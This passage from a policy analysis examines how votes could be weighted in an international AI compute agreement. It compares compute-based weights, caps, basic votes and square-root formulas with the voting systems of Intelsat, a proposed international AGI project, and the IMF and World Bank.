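The United States would have a further advantage if a majority could extend an expiring ruleset. It holds most of the compute, so it could extend a ruleset alone, and no group could extend one without it. Even if changes required 91% of the vote, which would give China a veto, the United States could keep a ruleset in force for as long as it wanted, or let one lapse that everyone else wanted to keep.

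### Why compute holders would want this rule

A cap on training runs has little effect on a country that has no chips to train with. In a country whose companies have spent heavily on data centres, it could leave expensive machines unable to do the work they were bought for. Under equal voting, governments that would lose almost nothing could impose the cap on those that would bear nearly all the loss. Weighting votes by compute gives the decision to the states whose machines the cap would restrict. The satellite organisation Intelsat used a similar principle when it tied votes to investment in a shared system.

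Compute weights also reflect how much of the world's AI each country would bring under an agreement. The agreement would leave out 72% of the world's compute if the United States did not join, and 10% if China did not. It would still cover almost all compute if every country without an AI data centre stayed out. The largest holders may never sign an agreement whose voting rule ignores this difference.

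The agreement would have a count of chips anyway, because whoever issues the devices' regular licences would know how many are active.

But these shares describe where compute is today, and strict limits would give companies a reason to build elsewhere. Lokshin (2026), in *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, modelled the cost of producing compute in 85 countries and found differences of only 12–20%, because chips are most of the cost and sell at a world price. Lokshin also found that doubts about regulation, finance and trust usually stop developing countries from turning cheap electricity into exports. A country trying to draw developers away from the agreement would face the same doubts, though customers fleeing a hard limit might tolerate more uncertainty.

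Companies care more about building quickly than about the price of power. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that a one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life, and ranks the United States and the United Arab Emirates as the most competitive places to build. An agreement that left out the Emirates because it has few chips now could soon leave a large amount of compute uncovered. The same could be true of several other countries whose votes would be close to zero at signing.

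### The regulated as regulators

The most votes would go to the states that the limits are meant to restrain. With 72% of the votes and a two-thirds threshold, the United States could by itself lower the training limit for everyone, or raise it whenever one of its companies wanted a larger run. The international rule would bind the United States no more than an American law would, and other countries' chips would enforce a rule that the United States could change without their consent.

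Aarne and Petrie fear rules aimed at one country's chips. Under compute weights, the United States could pass such a rule against Huawei's chips by itself. China would have little reason to put its data centres under an agreement like that, and only a voting threshold above 90% would protect it.

If votes were proportional to compute, people in countries without data centres would have no say over risks they share. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system would also harm people outside the states with chips. The argument that those who bear the burden should decide can therefore support votes for everyone, if one counts the harm from having no limits as well as the burden of the limits themselves.

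### Buying votes with chips

If more chips bring more votes, an agreement meant to restrain AI would reward states for adding chips. Commercial demand probably matters far more than votes to most buyers, and under simple-majority voting the United States would gain nothing by going from 72% to 75% of the votes, because it would already have a majority. The incentive would be strongest for a state just short of the share needed to block a change.

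If a change needs 85% of the votes to pass, a veto needs more than 15%. If all other countries stopped buying chips, China would have to expand its stock by nearly 60% to go from 10% of the world's compute to 15%. If the other countries' stocks grew by a factor of 2.6 in a year, the recent global rate, China's would have to grow by a factor of about 4.1 that year.

China could not easily gain votes by making its own chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and thinks the figure could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips. China would have to import the rest of the chips it needed, and American export controls limit what it can buy, so the United States could hold down China's share of the vote.

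The United States has already tried to cap chip imports for many countries at once. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) describes a rule that Washington later withdrew. It divided the world into tiers, and each country in the second tier, which ranged from Switzerland to Saudi Arabia, could import advanced chips equivalent to roughly 50,000 H100s between 2025 and 2027. A country could double its cap by aligning its own controls with American ones, and could get around the cap through approved American cloud companies. The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so the basic allowance would have carried about 0.25% of the votes.

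An agreement could remove the incentive to build compute for votes by fixing each state's voting weight on the day of signing, but the weights would soon be out of date. Josh You reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the compute sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Because the total stock is growing by a factor of 2.6 a year, more than 60% of it is less than a year old. A state that held 10% of the stock and bought nothing for a year would see its share fall below 4%.

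Regular updates would cause further disputes. The five American hyperscalers' share of the world's compute rose from 63% to 71% in less than two years. Europe 2031 forecasts that countries outside the United States, China and Europe will reach about 11% by the end of the decade, and lists announced projects of almost 24 gigawatts in the Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil. Some of these may never be built. Each recount could give one state a veto or take one away, so members would have reason to dispute the method every time.

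### Chips that nobody declares

Members could also dispute the count because some chips are hidden. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate is about a third of China's compute and 3% of the world's.

The range is wide because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI based one estimate on indictments and press investigations into chips leaving legal supply chains. The alleged cases total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, which Epoch assumed were between 10% and 80% of all smuggled compute. It based a second estimate on the number of dealers in China and how much each one sells. The two medians, about 530,000 and 700,000, are reasonably close, but both estimates depend heavily on news reports.

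If Epoch AI's world total already includes the smuggled chips under other owners, the median smuggling estimate raises China's ownership share by 3 points, to about 8%. China could then block a change alone if passing it required more than about 92% of the vote, instead of about 95%. The highest estimate in the range would give China around 12%, enough to block alone if the threshold were above about 88%.

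Customs records also have gaps. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. Voting weights would depend on which government's records the agreement used.

One way to discourage states from hiding chips is to give votes only for chips that carry the guarantee hardware and have a current licence. China, however, would gain less from the extra votes than from keeping its chips hidden. Declaring 660,000 H100-equivalents would add about 3 percentage points to its share of the vote, which would make no difference at most thresholds. Hiding them would give it about as much unrestricted compute as xAI owned at the end of 2025.

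### Caps, basic votes and square roots

Negotiators could still base votes on compute but adjust the formula to narrow the gap in votes between states. Suppose 100 states join. The United States has 72% of the compute, China has 10%, eighteen states have 1% each and eighty have none. The division of the last 18% is invented to illustrate how each adjustment would work.

A cap limits any one state's share of the votes and divides the excess among the others in proportion to their compute. Basic votes, which the IMF and World Bank also use, are split equally among all members and make up half of the total in this example. Under square-root weights, each state's votes are proportional to the square root of its compute, which reduces the American advantage over China from 7.2:1 to about 2.7:1.

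| Rule | United States | China | Eighteen small holders | Eighty states without compute | US blocks alone above | China blocks alone above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute only | 72% | 10% | 18% | 0% | 28% | 90% |
| Cap of 40% | 40% | 21.4% | 38.6% | 0% | 60% | 78.6% |
| Half basic votes | 36.5% | 5.5% | 18% | 40% | 63.5% | 94.5% |
| Square root | 28.6% | 10.7% | 60.7% | 0% | 71.4% | 89.3% |

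The cap benefits China most. If it were lowered to 25%, the United States and China would have 25% each, and either could block a change alone at any threshold above 75%. The United States would have to accept the same vote as a rival with a seventh of its compute. If the agreement counted compute by location, American companies could also get around the cap by building in friendly countries, whose governments would receive the votes.

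Basic votes are the only one of these repairs that gives any votes to states without chips. They also cut China's share almost in half, because China loses 5 percentage points of compute votes and regains half a point as one of 100 members. Basic votes must be a large share of all votes to have much effect. With 100 members, they would have to make up 31% to end the American majority and about 55% to end the American veto at a two-thirds threshold.

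Allocating votes by the square root of compute weakens the incentive to build more, because doubling a state's compute raises its votes by only 41% before everyone's shares are recalculated. Chandra and colleagues use the same property to keep wealthy contributors from dominating their scheme for AI agents. But the results depend on the number of small holders. If three states with 6% of compute each held the last 18%, instead of eighteen with 1% each, the United States would have 44.7% of the votes and China 16.6%.

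Weighting votes by the square root of compute also rewards dividing compute among states. If the EU's compute were spread evenly among its 27 members, they would have about five times as many votes separately as they would as a bloc. A state with only 0.01% of the world's compute, or about 2,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, would have more than 1% as many votes as the United States. Global South states could therefore gain votes fairly cheaply, but a rich state could also place 2,000 H100-equivalents in each of fifty friendly countries. Together, those countries would have 59% as many votes as the United States with 0.5% of the world's compute.

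In all three repaired versions, the United States could no longer pass a change alone at a simple majority, but it would keep its veto at a threshold of 75%. It might accept that exchange if it mainly wanted to avoid new limits on its own companies. China would have no veto at 75% in any version, and at 80% it would have one only under the cap.

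## Intelsat and the AI project modelled on it: votes by investment and use

Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites, gave its members votes in proportion to their stakes in the network. When it began in 1964, the United States had 61% of the votes, somewhat less than the country's present share of the world's compute. Nine years later, no member could cast more than 40% of the votes on the governing board, and the United States had lost its veto. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts Intelsat's rules to an AI project.

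The members owned the satellites jointly. Each government signed the financing agreement itself or named a company or agency to sign it. The United States named COMSAT, a private corporation it had created by law in 1962, and COMSAT also managed the system. Each signatory had a quota, which was both its percentage of the costs and its number of votes.

Negotiators set the quotas by estimating how much each country would use the satellites, based on its international telephone traffic. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) reports that the negotiators also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres. This raised the American share, because calls to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico qualified.

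### The largest member's vote plus 12.5

The interim treaty, reprinted in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), put a committee in charge. Ordinary decisions needed a simple majority of the votes cast, so the United States could pass them alone if enough other members attended to make a quorum. For fourteen kinds of important decision, including budgets, charges, large contracts and the choice of satellite, the supporters' votes had to exceed the largest member's vote by at least 12.5.

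At the start, the threshold was 73.5 votes out of 100. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 between them, so even with their support the United States was four votes short and needed European backing. Britain, France or West Germany alone could have provided the missing votes.

The margin fell to 8.5 if the committee had not decided after sixty days on the type of satellite for the first global system, a budget item, a contract or a launch. The United States then needed 69.5 votes, exactly the total it held together with Canada, Australia and Japan.

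| Supporters | Votes | At first (73.5 needed) | After sixty days (69.5 needed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 61 | Fails | Fails |
| United States and Britain | 69.4 | Fails | Fails |
| United States, Canada, Australia and Japan | 69.5 | Fails | Passes |
| United States, Britain and France | 75.5 | Passes | Passes |
| Everyone except the United States | 39 | Fails | Fails |

Together, the European members had 30.5 votes, enough to block any important decision for the first sixty days. After that, they had just too few to block a decision of these four kinds. The numbers look deliberate. Forethought reports that the United States had insisted on bringing Canada, Australia and Japan into the negotiations as a counterweight to Europe.

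When new members joined, existing members' quotas shrank in proportion, but the treaty limited newcomers to 17% in total. The American share therefore could not fall below about 50.6%, so the United States kept its majority on ordinary matters and its veto on important ones.

Under a fixed approval threshold of 75%, a member whose share grew to 76% could pass changes alone. This formula prevents that by requiring 12.5 percentage points more than the largest share, which works until that share reaches 87.5%. With 72% of the votes in a chip agreement, the United States would need 84.5% to pass a change. Adding China's 10% would not be enough, but adding the smaller holders' combined 18% would. If the margin fell to 8.5 points, China's support alone would be enough.

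In practice the committee made most of its decisions unanimously, as the treaty required it to try to do. Even so, the Europeans could bargain only over matters that the United States could never pass without their support.

### The end of the American veto

A permanent treaty replaced the interim one in February 1973. It divided authority among three bodies and weighted votes in only one of them (United Nations, *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"*, 1981).

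That body, the Board of Governors, ran the system and controlled budgets and contracts. Its members voted by investment share, up to the 40% limit. A substantive decision needed the support of at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes. A member with 40% could block that majority alone, so the treaty also let a decision pass if all but three governors supported it, however few votes they had. The United States therefore needed three other governors on its side to block a decision. A document of the Belgian Chamber of Representatives lists the end of the American veto among the changes from the interim arrangements.

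The treaty divided any votes above the 40% limit equally among the other governors. The cap in the earlier example of 100 states shared out the excess by compute, which more than doubled China's vote. If the excess were instead divided equally among all the other members, China would have 10.3% of the votes instead of 21.4%, and the eighty states without compute would have about 26% between them instead of none. However, Intelsat's board had only about twenty seats, so most small investors had to share seats. A group of five or more investors from the same region could claim a seat however little they had invested, but there were at most five such seats.

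The operating agreement (available from Malta's foreign ministry) set each signatory's investment share equal to its share of total satellite use. Intelsat measured use by the charges each signatory owed over six months, and recalculated the shares every March. A signatory whose share had grown bought part of the others' stakes. A signatory could also ask for a smaller share if others were willing to take more.

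Intelsat could calculate votes from its own accounts, and no member could gain votes by overstating its use without paying for it. A chip agreement would have to count hardware that some states might hide.

The minimum investment share was 0.05%. According to a US government position paper written before the negotiations on a permanent agreement, the interim committee had accepted this figure because small countries kept pressing for more than a token membership.

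Small countries had more influence in the two other bodies, where every member had one vote and substantive decisions needed two-thirds of those present and voting. Governments sat in the Assembly of Parties, and the companies and agencies that had invested sat in the Meeting of Signatories. The Assembly was formally the principal body, but it could only make recommendations to the Board on general policy. It could, however, expel a state that broke its obligations.

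The Assembly also voted on amendments to the treaty, which then had to be ratified either by two-thirds of the member states, with two-thirds of the total investment among them, or by 85% of the states, whatever they had invested. Once in force, an amendment bound every member that had not withdrawn. A member with more than a third of the investment could block the first route but not the second, so nearly all the small members acting together could change the treaty against the wishes of the largest.

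### Why the United States accepted less control

The United States could have built the network alone. COMSAT had raised $200 million from investors and ordered its first satellite before the interim treaty existed, and the American government had a monopoly on the rockets. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but concluded that they lacked the technology.

Forethought attributes the American decision mainly to the Cold War. President Kennedy wanted a quick success in the space race, and the government wanted to reach developing countries before they came under Soviet influence. A network imposed by Washington on other countries would have been poor propaganda. *Satellite Communications, Organizational Arrangements, and the Global Context of Entrepreneurial Activity*, by the historian Hugh Slotten, also partly links the Kennedy administration's change of policy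 to competition with the Soviet Union.

The likely alternative was a private network owned by AT&T, the American telephone company. It would have served mostly rich countries, using medium-altitude satellites that needed more expensive ground stations. The United States also needed some foreign cooperation, because other countries had to build or permit ground stations, and an international body in which countries had equal votes decided which radio frequencies satellites could use.

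Control mattered most to the United States at the start, when the committee would choose the type of satellite. The United States expected its technological lead to shrink, so it offered to renegotiate with the Europeans later if they first accepted terms that favoured it. It also kept the first talks small and outside the UN, where it expected developing countries to demand one vote per state.

By the time of the permanent negotiations, Intelsat had about 69 members. In an interview for COMSAT History, the American negotiator Abbott Washburn recalled that the other members wanted an international organisation, not one that the United States dominated. The permanent treaty could come into force only if two-thirds of the existing members, together holding two-thirds of the quotas, approved it. The United States held more than half of the quotas, so the other members could not reduce its control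 without its consent.

The other members got a satellite service and a return on their investment. They could own their ground stations and use inventions from Intelsat's contracts without paying royalties. When bids were comparable, the interim treaty favoured spreading contracts among members roughly in proportion to their quotas. Access to the technology and a say in how the system developed were among the main attractions for European governments.

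### An Intelsat for AI

Forethought's project would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Forethought defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. Companies would develop it under contract. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries could join later by buying equity. Taiwan would not be a founder, partly to make it easier for China to join.

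Votes would follow equity, divided as follows:

| Holder | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The eight other founders together | 15% |
| Countries in good standing | 10% |
| For sale to other countries, companies and individuals | 23% |

A country would be in good standing if it had not trained large models without permission or attacked any member. Half of the reserved 10% would be split equally among these countries and half by population. If 190 countries qualified, the equal half would give each of them less than 0.03%. The proposal lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, so it is unclear whether this share would carry votes. Non-members in good standing would get a share of the profits, access to some of the models, trade in AI products and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Other countries would be cut off from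 AI-related trade.

Most decisions would need only a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. For major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or what values to train into it, the main proposal requires two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Any four of the nine founders could therefore block a major decision, however little equity they had.

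The draft treaty in the appendix removes most of the smaller founders' protection by leaving out the founders' count and requiring only two-thirds of the votes. If China bought 15% of the equity, it and the United States could pass a major decision against all eight other founders. Companies could buy equity but not vote, which could help the United States further. If companies bought the whole 23% and the thresholds counted only equity that carries votes, the United States would have 67.5% of the vote and could make major decisions alone.

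The proposal would also bar members from training a model with more than 10²⁷ operations outside the project without the project's approval and oversight. The project could change this limit over time, but the draft's list of major decisions, which may be incomplete, does not include such a change. If changing the limit counted as an ordinary decision, the United States, with 52% of the votes, could lower it for everyone or raise it when American developers needed to exceed it.

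The project's hardware controls would restrain the United States more than its voting rules would. Half of the project's computing would be on American territory, but leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches for its data centres. If technically possible, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted models, and two-thirds of the founders would have to agree to decrypt them. This works like a k of n rule with nine equal votes, so six founders would have to cooperate, whatever their equity. Forethought intends both measures to protect the project if the United States tries to seize it.

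Forethought calls the small group of founders unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's people. It accepts the arrangement because the United States might otherwise develop AGI alone, with no formal constraint from other governments. Forethought describes the note as unfinished and expects many of the details to be wrong.

### Satellites owned together and chips owned separately

Intelsat's members voted mainly on satellites they had bought together. A member that lost a vote on a contract had to help pay for equipment it did not want, but it could keep using its own telephone network as before. Losing a vote on chip rules, by contrast, could stop a member's own data centres from doing the work it had built them for.

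Intelsat came closest to a vote of this kind over members' separate satellites. A member that planned its own system for international traffic had to consult the Assembly, where each state had one vote. The Assembly considered whether the new satellites would interfere with Intelsat's or cause Intelsat significant economic harm. Plans for domestic systems went to the Board, where votes were weighted by investment, and the Board considered only technical compatibility. Both bodies could only make recommendations. The treaty exempted satellites that were solely for national security, the kind of use that governments would guard most closely in an AI agreement.

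A US State Department record shows that even a recommendation could cause disagreement, in this case about what would happen if a proposal for separate satellites won some support but less than two-thirds. On one reading, a negative finding required a two-thirds vote against the satellites. The United States and other important delegations thought that failing to win two-thirds in favour was enough. This mattered to European governments because Washington had given them preliminary assurances about what it would do after a negative finding. Updates to a chip's ruleset raise a similar question, because the default after a failed vote determines which side has to find the votes.

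Weighting votes by investment also creates different incentives from weighting them by compute. According to the US government paper, almost all of Intelsat's members had at some time wanted a larger share of the investment. This did little harm, because a member that wanted more votes had to pay for more of the common system. Under compute weights, a member that wanted more votes would buy more chips for itself instead.

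States may accept unequal votes partly because they are paying into a common fund. Forethought's survey of voting structures tentatively concludes that Western allies would accept weighted voting, but says this may hold only in lending institutions or where members contribute substantial sums. One of its examples is ITER, a fusion research project that includes the United States, China, Russia, India and the EU. Votes depend on contributions, and the EU has about 45%, against roughly 10% for any other member. But the budget, amendments and the admission of new members require unanimity. Members of a chip agreement would mostly be paying for their own data centres, so a large holder could not claim extra votes for financing everyone else's.

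The Intelsat precedent fits the AGI project better than it fits a chip agreement, at least where members would vote on models they had financed together. It fits the project's limit on outside training less well, because the same equity votes would govern what other countries do with their own computers.

The United States also depends on its allies more for AI than it did for satellites, because it needs chips from Taiwan and chip-making machines from the Netherlands. Forethought expects this to improve the allies' bargaining position, though it might slow negotiations. AI's greater military importance could make the United States less willing to share the technology.

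Intelsat offers some encouragement to countries that accept a small vote at first in the hope of a larger one later. But its interim treaty had no expiry date. The target for a permanent agreement was January 1970, and the United States kept its majority until one replaced the interim treaty three years later. The draft AGI treaty allows much longer, with permanent arrangements due five years after the development of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes first. The United States gave up control of Intelsat when it expected its lead to shrink. The US share of the world's compute is growing, and Forethought acknowledges that a country whose dominance is increasing may be less willing to give up control.

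## The IMF and World Bank: votes by economic weight

The IMF and the World Bank base votes mainly on the size of each member's economy, unlike Intelsat, which could base them on use because it billed every member for what it used. The IMF lends to governments that run short of foreign currency, and the World Bank finances development. The 1944 Bretton Woods conference created both, and nearly every state now belongs to both. Negotiators of a chip agreement could therefore adopt a system of unequal votes under which the United States, China and most of the Global South already work together.

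### How a member gets its votes

Each IMF member has a quota, which sets how much money it must contribute. The IMF counts quotas in special drawing rights (SDRs), its own unit of account, worth about $1.30 each at the end of 2024. A member gets one vote for every SDR 100,000 of quota, plus an equal share of the basic votes, which make up 5.502% of all votes. With 191 members, each gets 1,452 basic votes.

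Ethiopia has a quota of SDR 300.7 million, as Yaregal (2026) reports in *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November to Approve 50% Quota*. Its votes are therefore

3,007 + 1,452 = 4,459,

or 0.09% of the total. Basic votes supply about a third of them. They supply 98% of the votes of Tuvalu, the smallest member, and less than 0.2% of those of the United States.

The official table for April 2025, from the IMF (2025), gives these totals. The African figure is the sum of the individual entries.

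| Member or group | Votes | Share of votes | Share of members |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 831,394 | 16.49% | 0.5% |
| Japan | 309,657 | 6.14% | 0.5% |
| China | 306,281 | 6.08% | 0.5% |
| India | 132,596 | 2.63% | 0.5% |
| 54 African members | 326,033 | 6.47% | 28.3% |

Governments negotiate the quotas, with a formula from 2008 as a guide. Colodenco, Asef Horno and Zucker-Marques (2025), in *A Challenging Imperative*, describe its four variables:

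| Variable | Weight | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | 50% | Average output over three years |
| Openness | 30% | Current payments to and from other countries |
| Variability | 15% | How far a country's receipts and capital flows swing around their trend |
| Reserves | 5% | Official holdings of foreign currency, gold and similar assets |

The GDP figure is a weighted average of GDP at market exchange rates (60%) and GDP at purchasing power parity (40%), which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries.

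For each variable, the IMF takes a member's share of the world total and multiplies it by the variable's weight, then adds up the results. A hypothetical member with 12% of GDP, 8% of openness, 6% of variability and 20% of reserves would score 6 + 2.4 + 0.9 + 1 = 10.3%. The IMF then raises every score to the power 0.95 and rescales the results to add up to 100%. This helps small members a little, because a member whose score is 100 times another's ends up with about 79 times the other's share.

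According to Colodenco and colleagues, the major economies struck a political deal on their IMF quota shares in 1944, and the formula's variables and weights were then chosen to fit it. The formula is therefore less neutral than it looks. Governments still depart from its result when it doesn't suit them. The present formula would give the United States 14.8% of the quotas, but it has 17.4%, which becomes 16.5% of the votes once every member's basic votes are added.

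### The 85% threshold

The IMF can settle most matters by a simple majority of the votes cast. The IMF (2016) lists the financial decisions that need more. Setting the interest rate on loans takes 70% of all votes. Changing quotas, selling gold, creating new SDRs and amending the treaty take 85%. The United States alone can block any decision that needs more than about 83.5%, so it can veto those that need 85% but not those that need 70%.

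The original treaty, printed in the U.S. Statutes at Large, set a lower threshold for changing quotas, at four-fifths of the votes. The United States then had 31% of the quotas listed in the treaty, far more than it needed for a veto. Its present share would be 3.5 points too small to veto a change under that threshold. The United States has lost nearly half its original share since 1944 but still has a veto because the members raised the threshold. In a chip agreement, a leading compute holder could likewise offer to accept a smaller share of the votes in return for a higher threshold.

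Groups can also reach the blocking share. The euro area and Britain together have more than a quarter of the quotas, which is more than enough. Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa have 14.1% of the votes and would need a mid-sized member, such as Indonesia, to join them. China, India and all 54 African members together have 15.2%, so they could block a change only if none of the larger African states voted for it.

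Amendments to the treaty must pass a second count, in which three-fifths of the members (now 115 of the 191) have to accept them, regardless of how many votes each member has. This requirement to win two counts at once is called a double majority. It lets small states block an amendment together, because the 77 smallest members have less than 4% of the votes, but an amendment fails if none of them accept it. Expelling a member also requires both 85% of the votes and a majority of the governors, the officials who represent each member.

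The count of states does not apply to quota changes, which redistribute votes. Small members have only their weighted votes on these changes, though no member's quota can change without its consent. The count also does not help small states pass an amendment. If all 190 members other than the United States voted for one, they would have only 83.5% of the votes, short of the required 85%.

### The World Bank's version

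The World Bank's main lending arm, the International Bank for Reconstruction and Development, has much the same system. Each share carries one vote, and basic votes make up 5.55% of the total, according to the World Bank's *EDS15 IBRD Voting Power*. Under the World Bank's *IBRD Articles of Agreement*, an amendment again needs the approval of three-fifths of the members with 85% of the votes. The United States has more than 15% of the votes, so it can veto amendments here too. Rich countries together have over 60%, according to *World Bank shareholding review must deliver a better deal for African governments* (2025), by the Bretton Woods Project, a campaign group.

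The World Bank's governors review its shareholdings every five years. In 2010 they moved votes towards developing countries and raised basic votes. Later reviews did much less, according to the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Why the World Bank’s Governance Reform Is Stuck* (2025). The 2015 review produced mainly a statement of principles, a 2018 reform shifted half a percentage point, and the 2020 review shifted nothing. The latest review began in 2025, and governors received a report on it in April 2026, the Development Committee's *Report to Governors at the Spring Meetings on the 2025 Shareholding Review* (2026).

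Vestergaarde and Wade trace the deadlock to a few governments. The United States resists a meaningful increase in China's votes, European states want to keep their single-country seats, and Japan does not want China to overtake it. The Bank's rules help all of them, because each member has the right to buy enough of any new capital to keep its percentage and so can refuse to let its share shrink. In the IMF, Japan still leads China by 3,376 votes out of five million.

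### How slowly the votes follow the economy

IMF members last agreed to redistribute quotas in December 2010. The package doubled total quotas and put Brazil, China, India and Russia among the ten largest members. Its key parts needed acceptance by 113 members with 85% of the votes. The Congressional Research Service's *IMF Reforms* (March 2014) reported that the United States, with 16.75% of the votes, had still not accepted. The reform took effect in January 2016, more than five years after the governors approved it. By then, 149 members with 94% of the votes had accepted, according to the IMF's *Acceptances of the Proposed Amendment of the Articles of Agreement*.

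The next increase, which governors approved in December 2023, would raise every quota by 50%, bringing the total to about SDR 716 billion without changing any member's share. It takes effect only when members with 85% of the quotas consent, and the first deadline was November 2024. By late October 2025, 132 members had consented, more than two-thirds of the membership, but they held only 72.78% of the quotas (IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent under the 16th GRQ*). In May 2026 the Executive Board, which runs the IMF from day to day, extended the deadline again, to 15 November 2026. Many governments needed approval at home before they could consent, even to a proportional increase.

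Members have agreed on the Diriyah principles to guide talks on the next redistribution of quota shares. The principles, published by the IMF (2026) in April, call for shares that better reflect members' positions in the world economy and protect the poorest members. They also call for gradual reform, "avoiding excessive change" in any member's share in a single review. Reviews can be up to five years apart, so a member whose economy is growing fast may have to wait through several before its share catches up. The principles include no target shares or date.

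The mismatch between votes and economic weight is already large. In a Boston University report, Colodenco and colleagues calculate that emerging and developing economies, including China, produce about 60% of world GDP, up from 35% in the 1980s, but have about 40% of the votes. China produces over 18% of world GDP and has 6% of the votes, while Japan produces 3.5% and has slightly more votes than China.

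These GDP figures use purchasing power parity, which raises the share of most poorer countries. The gap is smaller under the IMF's own formula, which uses a mix of variables. That formula would give emerging and developing economies 46% of the quotas, compared with 38% now. China would receive all of that gain, and the others as a group would lose a quarter of a percentage point. Sub-Saharan Africa's share would fall from 3.5% to 2.7%. Luxembourg would gain more than Indonesia, because the formula gives larger quotas to countries with large flows of money across their borders.

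So matching votes to economic weight would do little for most of the Global South. Raising basic votes would do more. In *Bretton Woods Institutions at 80*, the consultancy Development Reimagined proposes that basic votes make up half of all votes. The table compares the two changes, using 2025 quotas.

| Member or group | Share of votes now | Formula applied in full | Half of votes basic |
|---|---|---|---|
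| United States | 16.5% | 14.0% | 9.0% |
| China | 6.1% | 13.8% | 3.5% |
| Japan | 6.1% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| India | 2.6% | 3.5% | 1.6% |
| 54 African members | 6.5% | Lower south of the Sahara | 16.7% |

Either change would end the American veto over decisions that require 85% of the vote. If half of all votes were basic votes, the African members would gain a veto if they voted together, while China and India would each lose more than a third of their present share. China and Africa both have a case for reform, but they need different reforms. According to Hirschel-Burns and Zucker-Marques in *The IMF’s 17th General Review of Quotas Needs a New Formula*, basic votes could make up at most 14.3% of the total without ending the American veto.

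Basic votes began at 11.3% of the total and rose to about 16% in the late 1950s, as new states joined and quotas stayed the same. Quotas then grew while each member's basic votes did not, so the share had fallen to 2% by 2008. That year's reform raised it to 5.502% and fixed it at that percentage. The same dilution would happen much faster in a chip agreement, because compute grows so quickly. Suppose basic votes were fixed in number and made up half of the total at signing, and each unit of compute carried one vote. If compute grew by a factor of 2.6 a year, basic votes would fall to 28% of the total after one year and about 5% after three.

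### Creditors and borrowers

The usual defence of weighted votes is that creditors supply the money. An IMF member must pay its quota in full, so the countries with the most votes also have the most to lose if the IMF lends badly. The Congressional Research Service's *The World Bank* explains that the Bank can lend cheaply to poorer countries because richer ones back it financially. Most of their pledges are guarantees that the Bank can call on if it cannot pay its debts. Rich governments might pledge much less if the borrowers could outvote them on how to use the money.

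Defenders also point out that formal votes are rare. The IMF's Executive Board has 25 directors and usually decides by consensus, which gives a director with few votes a chance to persuade the others. But the directors know how the votes would add up, so the weights still matter. Blake and Payton argue that weights matter elsewhere too.

The directors also represent very different numbers of countries. Seven countries have a director to themselves, while 45 sub-Saharan members share three, who together cast 4.6% of the votes. The third seat, added in November 2024, gave the region another director but no more votes. In TimesLIVE's *African leaders see extra IMF seat as starting block for bigger voice* (2024), Tim Jones of the campaign group Debt Justice says the new seat does nothing to change the underlying inequality.

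Leaders in the Global South answer the creditors' argument by pointing out that the citizens of borrowing countries live with the reforms the IMF usually demands in return for a loan. In the year to April 2025, the IMF lent to 48 countries, all of them emerging or developing economies. Thirty-one were African, and the African members had 6.5% of the votes on the loan terms.

Another weakness of the argument from contribution is that an IMF member cannot get more votes just by paying more, as an Intelsat signatory could by using more of the network. A larger quota needs approval by 85% of the votes, so the United States can block it. Colodenco and colleagues quote the Brazilian economist Paulo Nogueira Batista's remark that "veto power is used to protect veto power". Members can also lend to the IMF voluntarily, but this does not add to their votes. China's small share is therefore poor evidence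 of how much it would be willing to contribute.

Some creditors accept part of the complaint. In October 2025 the UK government called for a World Bank that better represents low-income and vulnerable countries. It is unclear how much of its own share Britain would give up to achieve this.

### Whether the defence carries over to chips

IMF members vote on how to use money they have contributed. A chip agreement would also need money for inspectors, software and licensing offices, and the states that paid for these could reasonably ask for more say over the budget. But a decision to limit training runs would not spend anyone's contribution. A state with a large GDP but no chips to restrict would bring nothing to that decision beyond the size of its economy.

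A government can refuse an IMF loan if it dislikes the terms, though in a crisis it may have little choice. A chip-enforced rule, by contrast, would apply to every member's devices, including those of states that voted against it.

GDP is a poor measure of the compute a rule would restrict. The United States has about 72% of the compute acquired since 2022 but 16.5% of IMF votes. Japan has more IMF votes than China but far fewer AI chips. The United Arab Emirates plans to build huge data centres but has only 0.5% of the votes. Taiwan is not an IMF member, so it would have none. If compute holders want votes because the rules would restrict their machines, economic weights would meet that demand only by chance.

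Economic weight measures the risk from AI no better than compute does. Advanced economies have 60% of IMF votes but only about 15% of the world's people, and an AI catastrophe could threaten everyone. A large economy arguably has more to lose from a ban on useful AI, which would be a reason to give it some extra weight. But like the argument for compute weights, this leaves out the harm from having too few rules.

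One variable in the IMF's formula, variability, measures exposure. It gives more weight to countries whose foreign income swings sharply, because they are more likely to need help. A formula for AI votes could in principle include something similar, such as how badly a country would suffer from a large AI-enabled cyberattack, but it would be hard to find a number that rival governments would accept. The IMF's members have agreed that their variables should rest on "timely, high quality and widely available data", and no index of exposure to AI comes close to meeting that standard.

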